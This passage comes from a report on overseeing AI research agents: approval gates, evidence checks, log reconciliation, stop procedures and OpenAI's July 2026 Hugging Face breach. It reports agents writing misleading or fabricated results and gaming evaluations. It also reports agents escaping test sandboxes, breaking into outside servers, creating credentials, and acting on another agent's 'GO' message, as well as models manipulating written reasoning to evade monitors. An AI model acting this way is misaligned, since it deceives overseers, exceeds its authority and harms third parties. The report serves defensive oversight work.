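The same problem appears in research itself, where it is harder to spot. In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, Owen and Bye (2026) report early results from InnovationEval, Epoch AI's test of whether an agent can invent a training technique as good as one that people recently published. The agent has to come up with ideas, write the code, run experiments and analyze the results, and keep going until it succeeds or gives up. The technique to match was Self-Distillation Policy Optimization (SDPO), in which a model teaches itself from its earlier mistakes.

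Epoch AI asked GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5 to beat a strong existing method, with 3,000 GPU-hours each and no internet access. Neither model had seen the SDPO paper. On a generous reading, Sol's method achieved 35% of SDPO's gain, but it made training much slower. When Epoch AI compared scores after similar training times and left out the gains from repeated runs, the figure fell to 15%. Fable 5's method brought no improvement.

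Both agents nevertheless wrote up their work as a success. When progress stalled, each had repeated nearly identical training runs, which makes a high score by chance more likely. Both recognised in their transcripts that this would inflate the result. Fable 5 described its repeats as "purely to fish for better checkpoints", but in its write-up it mentioned them only in passing and for only some of the measurements. Sol left its repeats out of its write-up. Both also described their mechanisms at length, although these had little effect, and barely acknowledged the earlier work they had drawn on.

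This is one task and two models, so it can't establish how often agents do this. Owen and Bye also leave open how far the behavior was cheating, confusion or incoherence. They observe that the write-ups weren't directly untrue. This matters at a gate because the write-ups left out the important facts, so an approver who checked every sentence might have found nothing to object to.

### ResearchArena

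*How Far Are We From True Auto-Research?* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) measured how much a reader misses by seeing only the paper an agent wrote. In its test, ResearchArena, three coding agents running models from early 2026 (Claude Code, Codex and Kimi Code) each wrote three papers on each of 13 computer science topics, 117 in all.

An automated reviewer from Stanford scored each paper from the text alone, on a scale from 0 to 10. The three agents then reviewed every paper with read-only access to its code, logs and results, so that they could not alter what they were checking. Finally, two of the researchers went through each paper and its files by hand. They found three main ways in which the experiments failed:

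- **Fabricated results:** the paper's numbers or settings did not match the files. Zhang and colleagues also count faulty references here.
- **Underpowered experiments:** the evidence was too thin, for example one small dataset or a single random seed.
- **Plan/execution mismatch:** the agent left out experiments or comparisons that it had planned.

| | Claude Code | Codex | Kimi Code |
|---|---|---|---|
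| Average score from the paper alone | 5.45 | 4.93 | 4.24 |
| Average score with code and logs | 4.60 | 4.51 | 3.38 |
| Papers that contradict their files | 31% | 5% | 77% |
| Papers with faulty references | 36% | 8% | 72% |
| Papers with underpowered experiments | 26% | 41% | 82% |
| Papers that depart from the plan | 18% | 21% | 33% |

Claude Code's papers scored half a point higher than Codex's when judged on the text alone, but less than a tenth of a point higher when the files were checked too. Someone choosing follow-up work to fund from the papers alone would have preferred Claude Code's, even though nearly a third of them contradicted their own files. Codex mostly gave accurate reports of experiments that were too small. An approver should refuse a proposal that rests on invented numbers, but might ask for a larger test when the evidence is honestly reported but thin.

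The Stanford reviewer also had trouble judging papers written by humans. Zhang and colleagues gave it 100 papers that ICLR had accepted in 2025 and 100 that it had rejected. Human reviewers had scored the accepted papers 1.52 points higher on average, but the automated reviewer scored them only 0.25 points higher. Zhang and colleagues also read its reviews and judged which ones amounted to an acceptance. By that measure, it accepted 76% of the papers that ICLR had accepted and 52% of those that ICLR had rejected.

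Different AI reviewers produced the two sets of scores, so the files may not explain the whole drop. The contradiction rates are more reliable because they come from checking numbers against the results file. Newer models may fabricate less than these did, though later models produced the misleading write-ups in InnovationEval. When Zhang and colleagues reran Codex's GPU topics on eight faster processors, its score fell slightly, from 4.51 to 4.26, so a weak result alone may not justify an agent's request for a bigger machine.

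### What to put in front of the approver

*How Do Agents Fail on AutoResearch* (2026), which draws on 800 agent runs, explains that many failures leave no trace in the agent's report, so someone has to compare the report with the code, logs and data. *Reward Hacking Challenges Oversight of Autonomous Research Agents* (Huang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) found that models gamed their evaluations in 30.5% of open-ended research tasks without being told to, and called for independent recomputation and measurements outside the agent's control.

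The best first step is to recompute the key number, which is usually cheap. The hypothetical team's proposal for a full run with a lower learning rate rests on a short run that improved the score from 0.998 to 0.993. The executor could repeat the old and new settings three times each, outside the agent's workspace and with fresh random seeds, because the agent picked the original run for its good score. These six short runs would use 3 GPU-hours, or about $10 at the price used earlier, compared with 576 for the full run. If the original run is too large to repeat, the executor can at least load the saved checkpoint and score it again.

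A rerun can also expose differences between a description and the code. *From Prose to Properties* (2026) tested whether research claims hold up when software checks them, and its fresh runs revealed that one published paper stated a setting its released code did not use.

But a rerun reproduces a gamed score as reliably as a legitimate one. *fable is sota at cifar speedrun and specification gaming* describes Fable's attempt at a contest to train an image classifier as fast as possible. Fable cut the best time from 1.98 to 1.828 seconds, but it also gamed the contest's rules. People reran the solution 200 times and still needed an audit to separate the real speedups from the gaming.

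A held-out test, which uses data the agent never sees, catches some of what a rerun misses. The test becomes less reliable if the agent receives the score, because an agent that submits forty versions and keeps the best has in effect trained on the test, so only the approver should see the score. The agent can learn whether the approver accepted the proposal, but even that reveals a little about the test, so the team should replace the test from time to time.

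The approver also needs the raw record of each run, written by the executor, like the records LoopTitan's checker uses. Few approvers will read a whole log, but if each reported number links to the log line it came from, they can check one or two in a minute.

Finally, the page should show what the agent tried and dropped. *Human-Guided Agentic Research*, a proposed research agenda, lists what a person needs to know about an agent's search, including which paths it followed, which were dead ends, which it never explored, and why. Software can answer most of this by counting the runs and grouping those with nearly identical settings, which would have immediately exposed the repeats in InnovationEval. Only the agent can explain why it ignored a path, so the page should label that explanation as the agent's.

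For the learning-rate proposal, the page might look like this, with invented figures:

| Evidence | Who produces it | What the approver sees |
|---|---|---|
| Claimed gain | Research agent | 0.005, from one run |
| Recomputed gain | Executor | 0.001, averaged over three fresh seeds; runs with the same setting differ by up to 0.002 |
| Held-out gain | Executor | 0.001 |
| Attempts | Executor's log | 100 short runs, 14 of them repeats of the winning setting |
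| Dropped paths | Executor's log | Larger batches, tried nine times without a gain |
| Unexplored paths | Research agent | "I did not vary the model's depth because of the time limit" |

The agent's claim is true, since one run improved the score by 0.005. But the rows below it show that the real gain is probably a fifth of that or nothing, so most approvers would ask for more short runs before committing the machine for three days.

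None of these checks establishes that the comparison was fair. All three agents in ResearchArena tended to compare their methods with older ones, even when their own papers mentioned newer alternatives. In such cases, the recomputed number would be correct but the conclusion would still be misleading. Someone who knows the field has to ask what the agent compared its method with, and the page should leave them time to do so.

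### How often people refuse

Evidence helps only if the approver uses it. In manual mode, Claude Code asks the user before running most commands, and Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approve 97% of these prompts. Most commands are harmless, so even a perfect reviewer would approve most of them, and the high approval rate doesn't prove that users are careless.

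In an experiment described in the same post, a research vendor hired 1,053 professional testers for a coding study without telling them which behaviour it was measuring. Partway through each session, the vendor replaced one prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused it. Testers refused about 17% of these commands early in a session, but only about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

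This looks like a combination of approval fatigue, where people stop paying attention after many requests, and automation bias, where they accept a machine's proposals without checking them. Anthropic published the figures to justify replacing the prompts with an automated check, and the testers were not risking their own work. People who click quickly also reach their fiftieth prompt sooner, which may explain part of the decline. But even if developers rejected three times as many dangerous commands when working on their own projects, they would still approve more than half of them.

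Constant prompts also lead people to remove the gate. A quarter of interactive sessions in Claude Code start with permission checks switched off.

Users respond differently to plans, rejecting 39% of those that Claude Code presents for approval. Some of these rejections surely reflect a preference rather than a caught mistake, so the figure doesn't measure how well people detect errors. It does suggest that they read plans, which come less often than commands and describe the work in terms a person can disagree with. This favours asking people to approve research plans rather than individual commands.

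### Two hundred proposals a week

Suppose a laboratory's agents send 200 proposals a week that fall outside their approved limits. Reviewing them at ten minutes each takes about 33 hours, most of one person's working week. If software groups the proposals into 25 batches of eight and each batch takes 20 minutes to review, the total falls to about 8 hours.

Each proposal then gets two and a half minutes of attention. Suppose that four of the 200 should not run, and that a reviewer spots half of the bad ones in ten minutes each but only a quarter in two and a half. Batching then saves 25 hours of review a week but lets three bad proposals through instead of two. If the extra bad run wastes 576 GPU-hours, or about $2,010, batching saves money overall as long as an hour of the reviewer's time is worth more than $80. Saving 25 hours is a poor reason, however, to let through a bad proposal that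 would publish a false result.

Batching also prevents the approver from using early results to decide on later runs. If each of eight runs needs its own approval, the approver can refuse the other seven after a disappointing first result. A batch approval can restore some of this control by including a fixed rule, such as "start two runs, and start the rest only if the recomputed gain exceeds 0.002".

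The reviewer should be able to strike out a single proposal and sign the rest of the batch. If 2% of proposals are bad, about 15% of batches of eight contain at least one (1 − 0.98⁸). If the reviewer could only accept or refuse whole batches, refusing those would delay about 26 good proposals a week, and a reviewer who knew this would be tempted to let a doubtful proposal pass.

Proposals in a batch should test the same question under the same limits, and anything unusual should go to the reviewer separately. Grouping proposals this way can make them easier to judge than one at a time, because the reviewer can see repeats and drifting settings side by side. A laboratory can also measure its reviewers' performance as Anthropic's vendor did, by occasionally planting a proposal they should refuse. The laboratory must identify planted proposals to the executor so that it never runs them.

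### Whether human review becomes the bottleneck

Even the 8 hours a week may soon grow. OpenAI measured 3.1 agent-workdays for every human workday in mid-August 2026 and 5.7 by October. If proposals grew at the same rate, 200 a week would become almost 370 in about two months, and reviewing them separately would take 61 hours a week. OpenAI expects the least automatable tasks to take up more of researchers' effort and become the important bottlenecks. *Human-Guided Agentic Research* quotes Anthropic's argument that if people cannot review code as fast as Claude writes it, "human review will become the bottleneck to AI development".

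*Human-Guided Agentic Research* objects to calling human review a bottleneck, because the term implies that review should be removed and so makes it easier to justify automating the reviewer away. The term also implies that people only inspect finished work, when they could guide the research as it goes.

OpenAI's data give this objection some support. In the six months before its September post, a person intervened at least once in more than half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks. The count doesn't show how many of those tasks would have failed without help, and some interventions may have been trivial. Still, such frequent involvement makes it hard to argue that people merely slow the work down.

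Calling review "guidance" doesn't give people more time to do it. If the number of agents keeps growing, people will have to review less of their work. A laboratory that keeps every approval but gives each one ten seconds has in effect stopped reviewing without deciding to. It makes sense to give up routine approvals first, by widening the approved limits for work that uses few resources and can be thrown away. Reviewers can then use their time to choose questions, judge surprising results and approve large runs.

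### A second model as approver

In Claude Code's auto mode, a second model makes most approval decisions. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes the original design. Reading files and editing within the project need no approval. Every other action goes through a quick check that errs towards blocking. A slower check, which reasons about the action, then reviews anything the quick one flagged. After three refusals in a row or twenty in a session, the system stops and defers to the user.

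The second model's main advantage is that fatigue doesn't affect it. In the tester experiment, it blocked 89% of the dangerous commands regardless of session length. In Anthropic's internal use, it flagged an attempt by Claude to kill processes and delete jobs across a cluster, which would have destroyed training runs in progress on hundreds of GPUs.

The approver also sees only the user's messages and the agent's actions. Anthropic removes the agent's explanations so that the agent cannot use them to persuade the approver. It found that the check worked less well when the approver was given both these explanations and the tools' output. This agrees with what Kodathala and colleagues found when they tested models as approvers.

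Still, the second model missed 17% of 52 real cases in which an agent had gone beyond what its user wanted. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the model had identified the danger but wrongly treated the user as having agreed to it. A request to "clean up the PR" (a pull request), for example, does not authorise overwriting the project's history. A research pipeline can avoid many of these errors by checking whether the approval record covers the action and never having a model infer consent.

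Having a person check the commands that the model allows adds little. In the tester experiment, people caught only 6 of the 116 commands that the model missed, which would have raised the combined catch rate from 89.0% to 89.6%. They caught about 5% of the commands the model missed but 15% of those it blocked, which suggests that people and the model tended to miss the same commands, although six catches is a small number.

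Two models are likely to share more than that, because they learn from much of the same text and through similar training. In ResearchArena, both the Stanford reviewer and the reviewing agents gave papers credit for being honest about negative results, which human reviewers would not have counted as a strength. Using a model from another company helps only partly. Smyth and colleagues tested models from several developers, and every one misled the reader in most of its incomplete reviews. Since those tasks were reviews, a model approver may well approve a proposal after claiming to have read logs it never opened. The pipeline should reject the approver's verdict unless the access record shows that it opened the logs.

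The 89% figure also concerns commands that look dangerous. Deciding whether a gain is real and worth 576 GPU-hours is a different task, and ResearchArena gives much less reason to trust models with it. Anthropic still recommends that users review Claude's actions for high-stakes changes to production systems.

For actions outside approved limits, a second model is therefore most useful as an extra check that can reject proposals. It can return weak ones to the agent before anyone spends time on them, and list objections for the person who decides. Its approval should not count toward the decision, and the approval page probably shouldn't show it, since a reviewer who sees "approved by the checking model" has one more reason not to examine the proposal.

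The team should test the second model on cases its developers have never seen. Apollo Research, an AI safety company, did this for auto mode with synthetic attacks. After Anthropic strengthened the check, Apollo retested it on a withheld set. The model caught about half of the attacks it had previously missed and missed about 2% of those it had previously caught. Its overall miss rate fell from 12% to 7%.

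### When a record justifies more autonomy

A team can reasonably stop requiring approval for a type of action once reviewers who check carefully have almost always approved it. Hundreds of approvals from someone who clicked through the prompts don't show that the actions deserved approval. Successes that involved human help don't count either, and they make up more than half of the longer successes in OpenAI's data.

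Simple statistics show how long the record must be. If n careful, independent checks find no proposal that deserved refusal, then with 95% confidence the true rate of bad proposals is below about 3/n, because (1 − p)ⁿ falls to 0.05 when p is close to 3/n. In the earlier calculation, asking about a job pays only when p × L > W, where L is the cost of the job and W the cost of waiting. So a team can stop asking when 3/n is less than W/L, that is, when

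n > 3L / W

Suppose an eight-GPU machine stands idle for the hour it takes to get an answer, so W is 8 GPU-hours. For a two-hour job on the whole machine, L is 16 GPU-hours and six clean checks are enough. For a full run of 576 GPU-hours, the team needs 216 clean checks. The formula counts only wasted machine time, so it can't justify automatic publication or model deployment.

The record also applies only to the kind of work that produced it. OpenAI's agents are much better at monitoring training runs than at writing code that serves models, so a good record on one is weak evidence of reliability on the other. Whom the action affects also matters. Anthropic's *Running auto mode in production* describes an engineer who uses auto mode for all his own coding but switches back to manual review when Claude comments on other people's code for him.

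Random checks should continue after the team stops asking, and a new model should start with an empty record. The record for the largest jobs may therefore never become long enough. At three days each, 216 full runs would occupy the team's only machine for 21 months, and the team would probably replace the model several times in that period.

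## Detecting actions nobody approved and stopping the work

An approval gate controls only the actions that pass through it. An agent that finds a forgotten credential, or a colleague who reruns something by hand, can start a job without a proposal. Approvers won't know about either job unless the team checks what ran.

### Comparing the logs with the approvals

Bookkeepers compare a firm's accounts with its bank statement and explain every difference. A program reconciles a research pipeline in the same way, by comparing the machines' logs with the approval records, which show who approved exactly which action, when and on what evidence. Clymer and colleagues recommend that developers detect unauthorised training runs, which mostly means making this comparison.

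A pipeline needs at least three logs, because each covers actions that the others can miss:

| Log | What it lists | What it can reveal |
|---|---|---|
| Scheduler | Each job's account, code version, GPUs, start and end | A training run on the team's own machines |
| Network | Each connection out of the cluster, and the job behind it | An upload, or a job that should be offline but isn't |
| Billing | Charges from cloud and model providers | Machines that someone rented elsewhere with a leaked key |

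The executor labels each job with its proposal's one-time number. The reconciliation program uses that number to look up the approval, then checks that the job's code, GPUs and running time match it. Jobs that run under pre-approved limits carry the hash of those limits instead, and the program also checks their total against the limits.

The program also has to check that each approval has a matching job. An approval without one has usually expired unused, but the job may have run somewhere the scheduler doesn't cover.

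Detecting unapproved actions depends on logs that agents can't edit. Each system should copy its log entries, as it writes them, to a separate machine that neither the agents nor the executor can change. METR argued in October 2026 that teams should treat such monitoring tools as security-critical infrastructure, because AI systems are starting to cover up evidence of misbehaviour.

### Nine mismatches in 1,000 jobs

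Suppose that the hypothetical team's scheduler logs 1,000 jobs in two weeks, most of them short runs within approved limits. The program matches 991 and lists the other nine:

| Jobs | What the program finds | Explanation | What the team does |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | A second job with the same number | The scheduler automatically retried a job after a machine fault | Adds one retry to the approved limits and counts its hours |
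| 3 | A job that differs from its approval | Someone changed it after approval | Finds out who and why, and requires a new signature for changes |
| 1 | A job with no number | Nobody proposed it | Stops the work until someone can explain it |

The retries are harmless, but the new rule for them should accept a second job only if the first one failed and the code is identical. If the program accepted any job labeled "retry", an agent could hide a job by giving it that label.

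The three altered jobs are more worrying. The executor compares the hash before launching a job, so either that check failed or the changes came after launch. For example, a Slurm administrator can extend a running job's time limit, and a colleague whose run is 98% finished has a legitimate reason to ask. Such an extension is the same kind of shortcut as the Toronto laboratory's edit to its injection limit. If a 72-hour run on eight GPUs lasts 90 hours, it uses 144 GPU-hours that nobody approved, worth about $500.

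The first clue to where the unproposed job came from is the account that submitted it. If it was a colleague's account, the job was probably a quick test that someone forgot to mention. The executor's account would be much worse, because it would mean that either the executor has a serious bug or something else has its credentials, and the team could no longer rely on the other 999 jobs either.

Nine mismatches in 1,000 is 0.9%, so a team that investigated only when the rate exceeded 1% would have investigated none of them. The team should require an explanation for each mismatch, whatever the rate.

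Checking a random sample has a similar weakness. Suppose the team checks 300 jobs and finds no mismatch. By the 3/n rule for clean checks, the true rate could still be about 1% at 95% confidence:

(1 − 0.01)³⁰⁰ ≈ 0.05

At that rate, ten jobs in every 1,000 would not match their approvals. If only one of the 1,000 was never proposed, a sample of 300 has a 70% chance of missing it.

A program can compare 1,000 records in seconds, so there is no reason to accept those odds. Sampling makes sense for checks that need a person, such as reading a script to see whether it did what the agent's note described. The comparison should run continuously. If the team reconciled its logs every two weeks, an unapproved three-day run could finish, and another agent could build on the resulting model, before anyone noticed.

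A search of the records can also miss incidents because it leaves some records out. In July 2026, Anthropic searched for cases in which Claude had reached the internet during cybersecurity evaluations that were supposed to be offline. It scanned about 141,000 transcripts where it believed access had been possible, and found three incidents in which Claude gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems. But Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) explains that the scan relied on an AI agent's search, which missed a set of transcripts. Anthropic discovered the omission in August while gathering files for METR, and the missing transcripts contained a fourth incident, from January.

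Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts. A first pass looked for signs of internet access, such as public web addresses, and Claude reviewed the 9.2 million transcripts that it flagged. The review found the same four incidents and nothing else as serious. In all four, Claude had been told it was working in an offline simulation, but a misconfiguration had connected it to the internet. A network log that recorded which evaluation each connection came from could have exposed the mismatch in January, without anyone having to guess which transcripts to read.

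### The order of a stop

A mismatch that nobody can explain may mean that something is still running, so the team needs a procedure for stopping the work. The order of the steps matters:

1. Freeze the queue, so that the scheduler starts nothing new and the executor accepts no proposals. If the team halted the running jobs first, the scheduler would give their GPUs to the next jobs in line.
2. Revoke credentials, including the executor's scheduler token, the agents' keys to their language models and any key that can create new credentials. Otherwise, an agent could start work elsewhere while people were still halting its jobs.
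3. Halt running jobs. Suspending a suspicious job preserves its memory for investigators, while an ordinary training run can save a checkpoint before it stops.
4. Disable scheduled restarts. Many systems automatically relaunch whatever stops, and a timer may wake an agent every hour. While the queue is frozen, these jobs pile up in it, and they would all start when it reopened.
5. Keep the logs. Someone has to turn off automatic deletion and copy the disks before anyone repairs or rebuilds a machine.
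6. Require a fresh approval to resume. The old approvals lapse, because the people who gave them did not know what the team has since learned.

Whoever stops the work needs an account that the second step doesn't revoke, with its credentials stored outside the cluster. A team can easily overlook this and lock itself out.

Stopping work should require much less authority than resuming it, which should always take a named person's decision. Anyone on the team should be able to freeze the queue, and so should the reconciliation program, because a mistaken freeze is cheap and easy to reverse. Half an hour of idle time costs about $14 on an eight-GPU machine, but about $17,000 on a cluster of 10,000 GPUs. The larger figure would make a junior engineer hesitate, so a large laboratory has to decide in advance who may stop what.

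The team can rehearse the whole procedure by having one member secretly start a harmless job without a proposal. They can then record how long it takes for someone to notice the job and how long it takes for the job to stop.

### The warnings before OpenAI's July 2026 incident

In July 2026, OpenAI was running internal evaluations of its models' cybersecurity capabilities. These were meant to be analysis, returning a score and changing nothing. But the models got out of their test environments and broke into parts of OpenAI's research infrastructure and into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and datasets. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) attributes most of the activity to an unreleased research model, though GPT-5.6 Sol also took part.

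According to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach*, agents ran their own code on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers and downloaded four private code repositories. Inside OpenAI, they could read 956 stored secrets, including credentials from the company's security monitoring tool.

Reconciling the scheduler's log would probably not have caught this, because the evaluations were jobs that OpenAI meant to run. The mismatch was in what the jobs did. Agents without permission to use the internet or communicate with each other were doing both, and people at OpenAI noticed signs of this several times:

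| Date | Warning | Response |
|---|---|---|
| Late May | An internal team saw an agent using an improvised message board, and agents reaching the internet without permission | The leaders who handled the July 5 incident did not know how significant this was |
| June 27 | A security tool raised an alert, which responders traced to agents using the message board | On-call staff decided that the evaluation did not need to stop |
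| July 4–5 | Heavy agent activity made an internal service fail | OpenAI opened a security incident, removed exposed credentials, rebuilt the service and resumed the evaluations |
| July 16 | Hugging Face announced that it had suffered a breach | OpenAI connected the breach to its own agents on July 20 |
| July 19 | A security alert flagged unusual use of credentials | OpenAI investigated and began stopping the evaluations |

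Nearly eight weeks passed between the first of these warnings and the decision to stop. OpenAI acknowledges that, in hindsight, some early signals should have led to an earlier response. That qualification is fair, since on-call staff see many alerts and most turn out to be nothing. But if every mismatch had required an explanation, someone would have had to ask in May how an offline evaluation had reached the internet, and the May and June warnings would have been on the same list.

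The restart of the evaluations in early July was the best chance to prevent the breach. OpenAI had already taken several of the right steps, including removing credentials. But it resumed the evaluations before it understood what the agents had been doing. The agents regained internet access on July 8, the day OpenAI finished rebuilding the service, and broke into Hugging Face three days later. A new approval would have helped only if the approver had known about the message board.

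Rebuilding the service also wiped the message board. OpenAI later reconstructed the events in detail, so it evidently had other records. A smaller team that rebuilt a machine without copying its disk might lose the only evidence.

Revoking credentials is also harder than it sounds. On July 19, in a separate test, another internal model found a key that earlier agents had left behind and used it to create an administrator credential. If the team revokes only the credentials on its own list, it will miss any that agents have created.

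The agents were mostly trying to cheat on the test by finding the answers elsewhere. Before the incident, 198 of the evaluation's 898 tasks had never been solved by any OpenAI model, and these made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. Some agents already had the correct answer but wrongly believed that the grader required more, so they kept going for days with nothing to gain. Limiting the effort agents could spend on each task, and giving them an accepted way to give up, might have ended much of this activity early.

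In one exchange, an agent recognised that running code on Hugging Face's systems was outside its task, and it paused. Another agent then posted "GO" on the message board with a six-minute deadline, and the first agent treated the message as authorisation and continued. OpenAI is now training its models to distrust unauthorised instructions, which should help, but an executor that acts only on signed approvals would not depend on an agent's judgement about who can authorise an action.

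### From alert to pause

OpenAI first responded by shutting down its container service on July 20. The service provides the isolated environments where models run code during training, and OpenAI later restored it with tighter restrictions. The company also stopped using its most advanced models in research clusters for any run that could execute code or reach the internet. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes how teams then reviewed the workloads one at a time to decide which could safely resume. Reinforcement learning on the newest models intended for release stopped for two weeks.

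The lasting changes limit what a compromised job can reach. OpenAI now requires stronger isolation for jobs that run code written by models, and it has removed shared services that might be vulnerable. It has also reduced standing privileges, which are permissions an account holds even when it isn't using them.

OpenAI also extended its monitoring. Before the incident, it monitored many training runs and most internal use of coding agents, but not these evaluations. The new system covers all reinforcement learning and evaluations that use tools, for models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol. Small detectors inspect the model's internal activity at every token (the short pieces of text that a model produces one at a time) and pass anything suspicious to slower, more thorough automated investigators.

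OpenAI aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes after the system flags concerning activity. For the most serious alerts, the system pages the safety, security and research teams. If they cannot show within another 30 minutes that the alert is false, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity.

On June 27, the evaluation continued because on-call staff saw no need to stop it. Under the new rule, staff pause the work when they are unsure and need evidence to let it continue. OpenAI has also written clearer rules about who can stop a run and who can approve a restart, and it wants severe alerts to eventually trigger automatic shutdowns.

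The two half-hours still add up to an hour. An earlier OpenAI model needed that long to find a way out of its sandbox, and it then opened pull request 287. Alerts suit harm that builds up slowly, such as wasted compute. If nobody has approved publishing a result or replacing a model in service, the executor has to block the action beforehand, because pausing the work an hour later can't undo it.

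Monitoring also takes a lot of compute. OpenAI estimates that it adds roughly 20% to the compute that monitored models use to produce their outputs. For every 1,000 GPUs running those models, about 200 more would be needed for monitoring, although the amount varies widely between workloads. Reconciling logs takes almost no compute by comparison, but it detects only jobs, connections and charges.

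OpenAI's current monitoring of chains of thought, the reasoning that models write out as they work, would have given it a modest head start, paging the security team more than a day before the breach at Hugging Face. However, OpenAI already knew what to look for when it tested this. People had noticed the same kind of behaviour more than six weeks before the breach, so the larger failure was not in detection but in passing on the warning and acting on it.

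Monitoring models' written reasoning may also become less reliable. *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work* (Kahn, 2026) quotes OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, as writing that the company's ability to rely on it is "progressively diminishing". Newer models can manipulate their written reasoning, and they sometimes complete complex tasks without writing any. This is a good reason to keep the plainer logs as well, because a GPU-hour appears in the scheduler's log and on the bill whatever the model wrote.

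OpenAI's internal monitoring had weaknesses in October as well. An employee of METR and one of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, spent three weeks trying to defeat it and found several new vulnerabilities. Planting a job that nobody proposed tests a pipeline's detection in the same way.

### Where the compute goes during a pause

When a company pauses one kind of work, its other work can expand, as happened after OpenAI restricted Astra in August. Astra had no part in the Hugging Face breach, but OpenAI was worried about its cyber capabilities. Within a week, the number of GPUs for Astra-class models fell 59.2%, while the number for other models rose 17.2%, offsetting about 85% of the drop.

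These percentages imply that, of every 1,000 GPUs beforehand, about 255 would have been working on Astra-class models and 745 on others. A week later, the figures would have been about 104 and 873, so the total fell by only 2%.

One week of data can't prove that the restriction caused the whole shift, but OpenAI also had reports of researchers finding other uses for compute they could no longer use on Astra. The company concludes that compute stays valuable under new controls and will naturally move to other work.

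The July shutdown of the container service sharply reduced the compute going to reinforcement learning while teams adapted their work, because training depended on that service. Stopping something that every job needs therefore slows research as a whole, whereas restricting one model mainly changes which models get trained.

The right kind of stop depends on the risk. If the danger lies in one model's abilities, as OpenAI feared with Astra, it makes sense to move the GPUs to weaker models. This also makes the restriction easier to keep, because nobody has to justify leaving the GPUs idle. But if the danger lies in a leaked credential or a flaw in a shared service, the replacement jobs may be just as exposed as the originals. Agents running on two different models took part in the July breach, for example.

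When the team decides on a pause, it should also decide what happens to the freed compute. Suppose it halts a full run with 400 GPU-hours left. If the executor returns those hours to the shared balance, waiting agents will claim them at once, and the machine will be as busy as before. The team may then believe it has slowed down when it has only switched to other work. To prevent this, the ledger can keep the hours reserved until a person releases them or assigns them to something else.

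### What an outside reviewer can confirm

Outsiders have to rely on what a company chooses to show them. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) gave METR's best guess that the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned Anthropic models was low as of July 2026, mainly because of the models' limited abilities rather than the company's safeguards. Examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version of its report made them think its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. They worked only from Anthropic's internal report, so they could judge its argument and compare the two versions but could not check the underlying logs.

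Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted the review, though it did neither. An outside reviewer could confirm much more by checking a sample of the company's scheduler logs against its approval records. The reviewer would need only hashes, times and signatures, not the research itself.

### The AI Kill Switch Act

No US federal law yet requires AI companies to be able to stop their systems. Congressmen Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced the AI Kill Switch Act on July 23, 2026, two days after OpenAI disclosed its part in the breach. In late November the bill was still in the House Homeland Security Committee, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026). Lieu wants Congress to pass it before the current session ends, after which the sponsors would have to reintroduce it.

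The bill would require developers of the most powerful systems to keep the technical ability to slow, suspend or shut them down. Companies would have to report serious incidents to the Department of Homeland Security within 15 days, and the department could order a slowdown or shutdown. Broadband Breakfast reports a maximum fine of $2 million a day, or $20 million a day for a company that ignores an emergency order. *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (Office of Congressman Ted Lieu, 2026) adds that the bill would preserve forensic records, just as the stop procedure keeps the logs.

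A separate Senate bill, John Kennedy's AI Emergency Button Act, would let the companies decide whether to use the switch. On September 16, Kennedy asked the Senate to advance it by unanimous consent, which a single objection can block. According to The Express Tribune's *US Senate blocks AI ‘kill switch’ bill amid debate over superintelligence risks* (2026), Rand Paul objected that the requirement was so open-ended that it could apply to search engines and medical software. Paul proposed a committee to study the risks instead, and Kennedy rejected that as a further delay.

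Lieu's bill avoids most of Paul's objection by covering very few systems. A system's training must have cost more than $100 million in computing, and a company that offers the system to others must have earned at least $500 million from it in the previous year. But the bill would also miss much of what happens inside a research pipeline, because it covers only systems that companies offer to third parties and excludes incidents during "red-teaming or other structured testing". The Hugging Face breach began in that kind of test, and the model mainly responsible had never been released.
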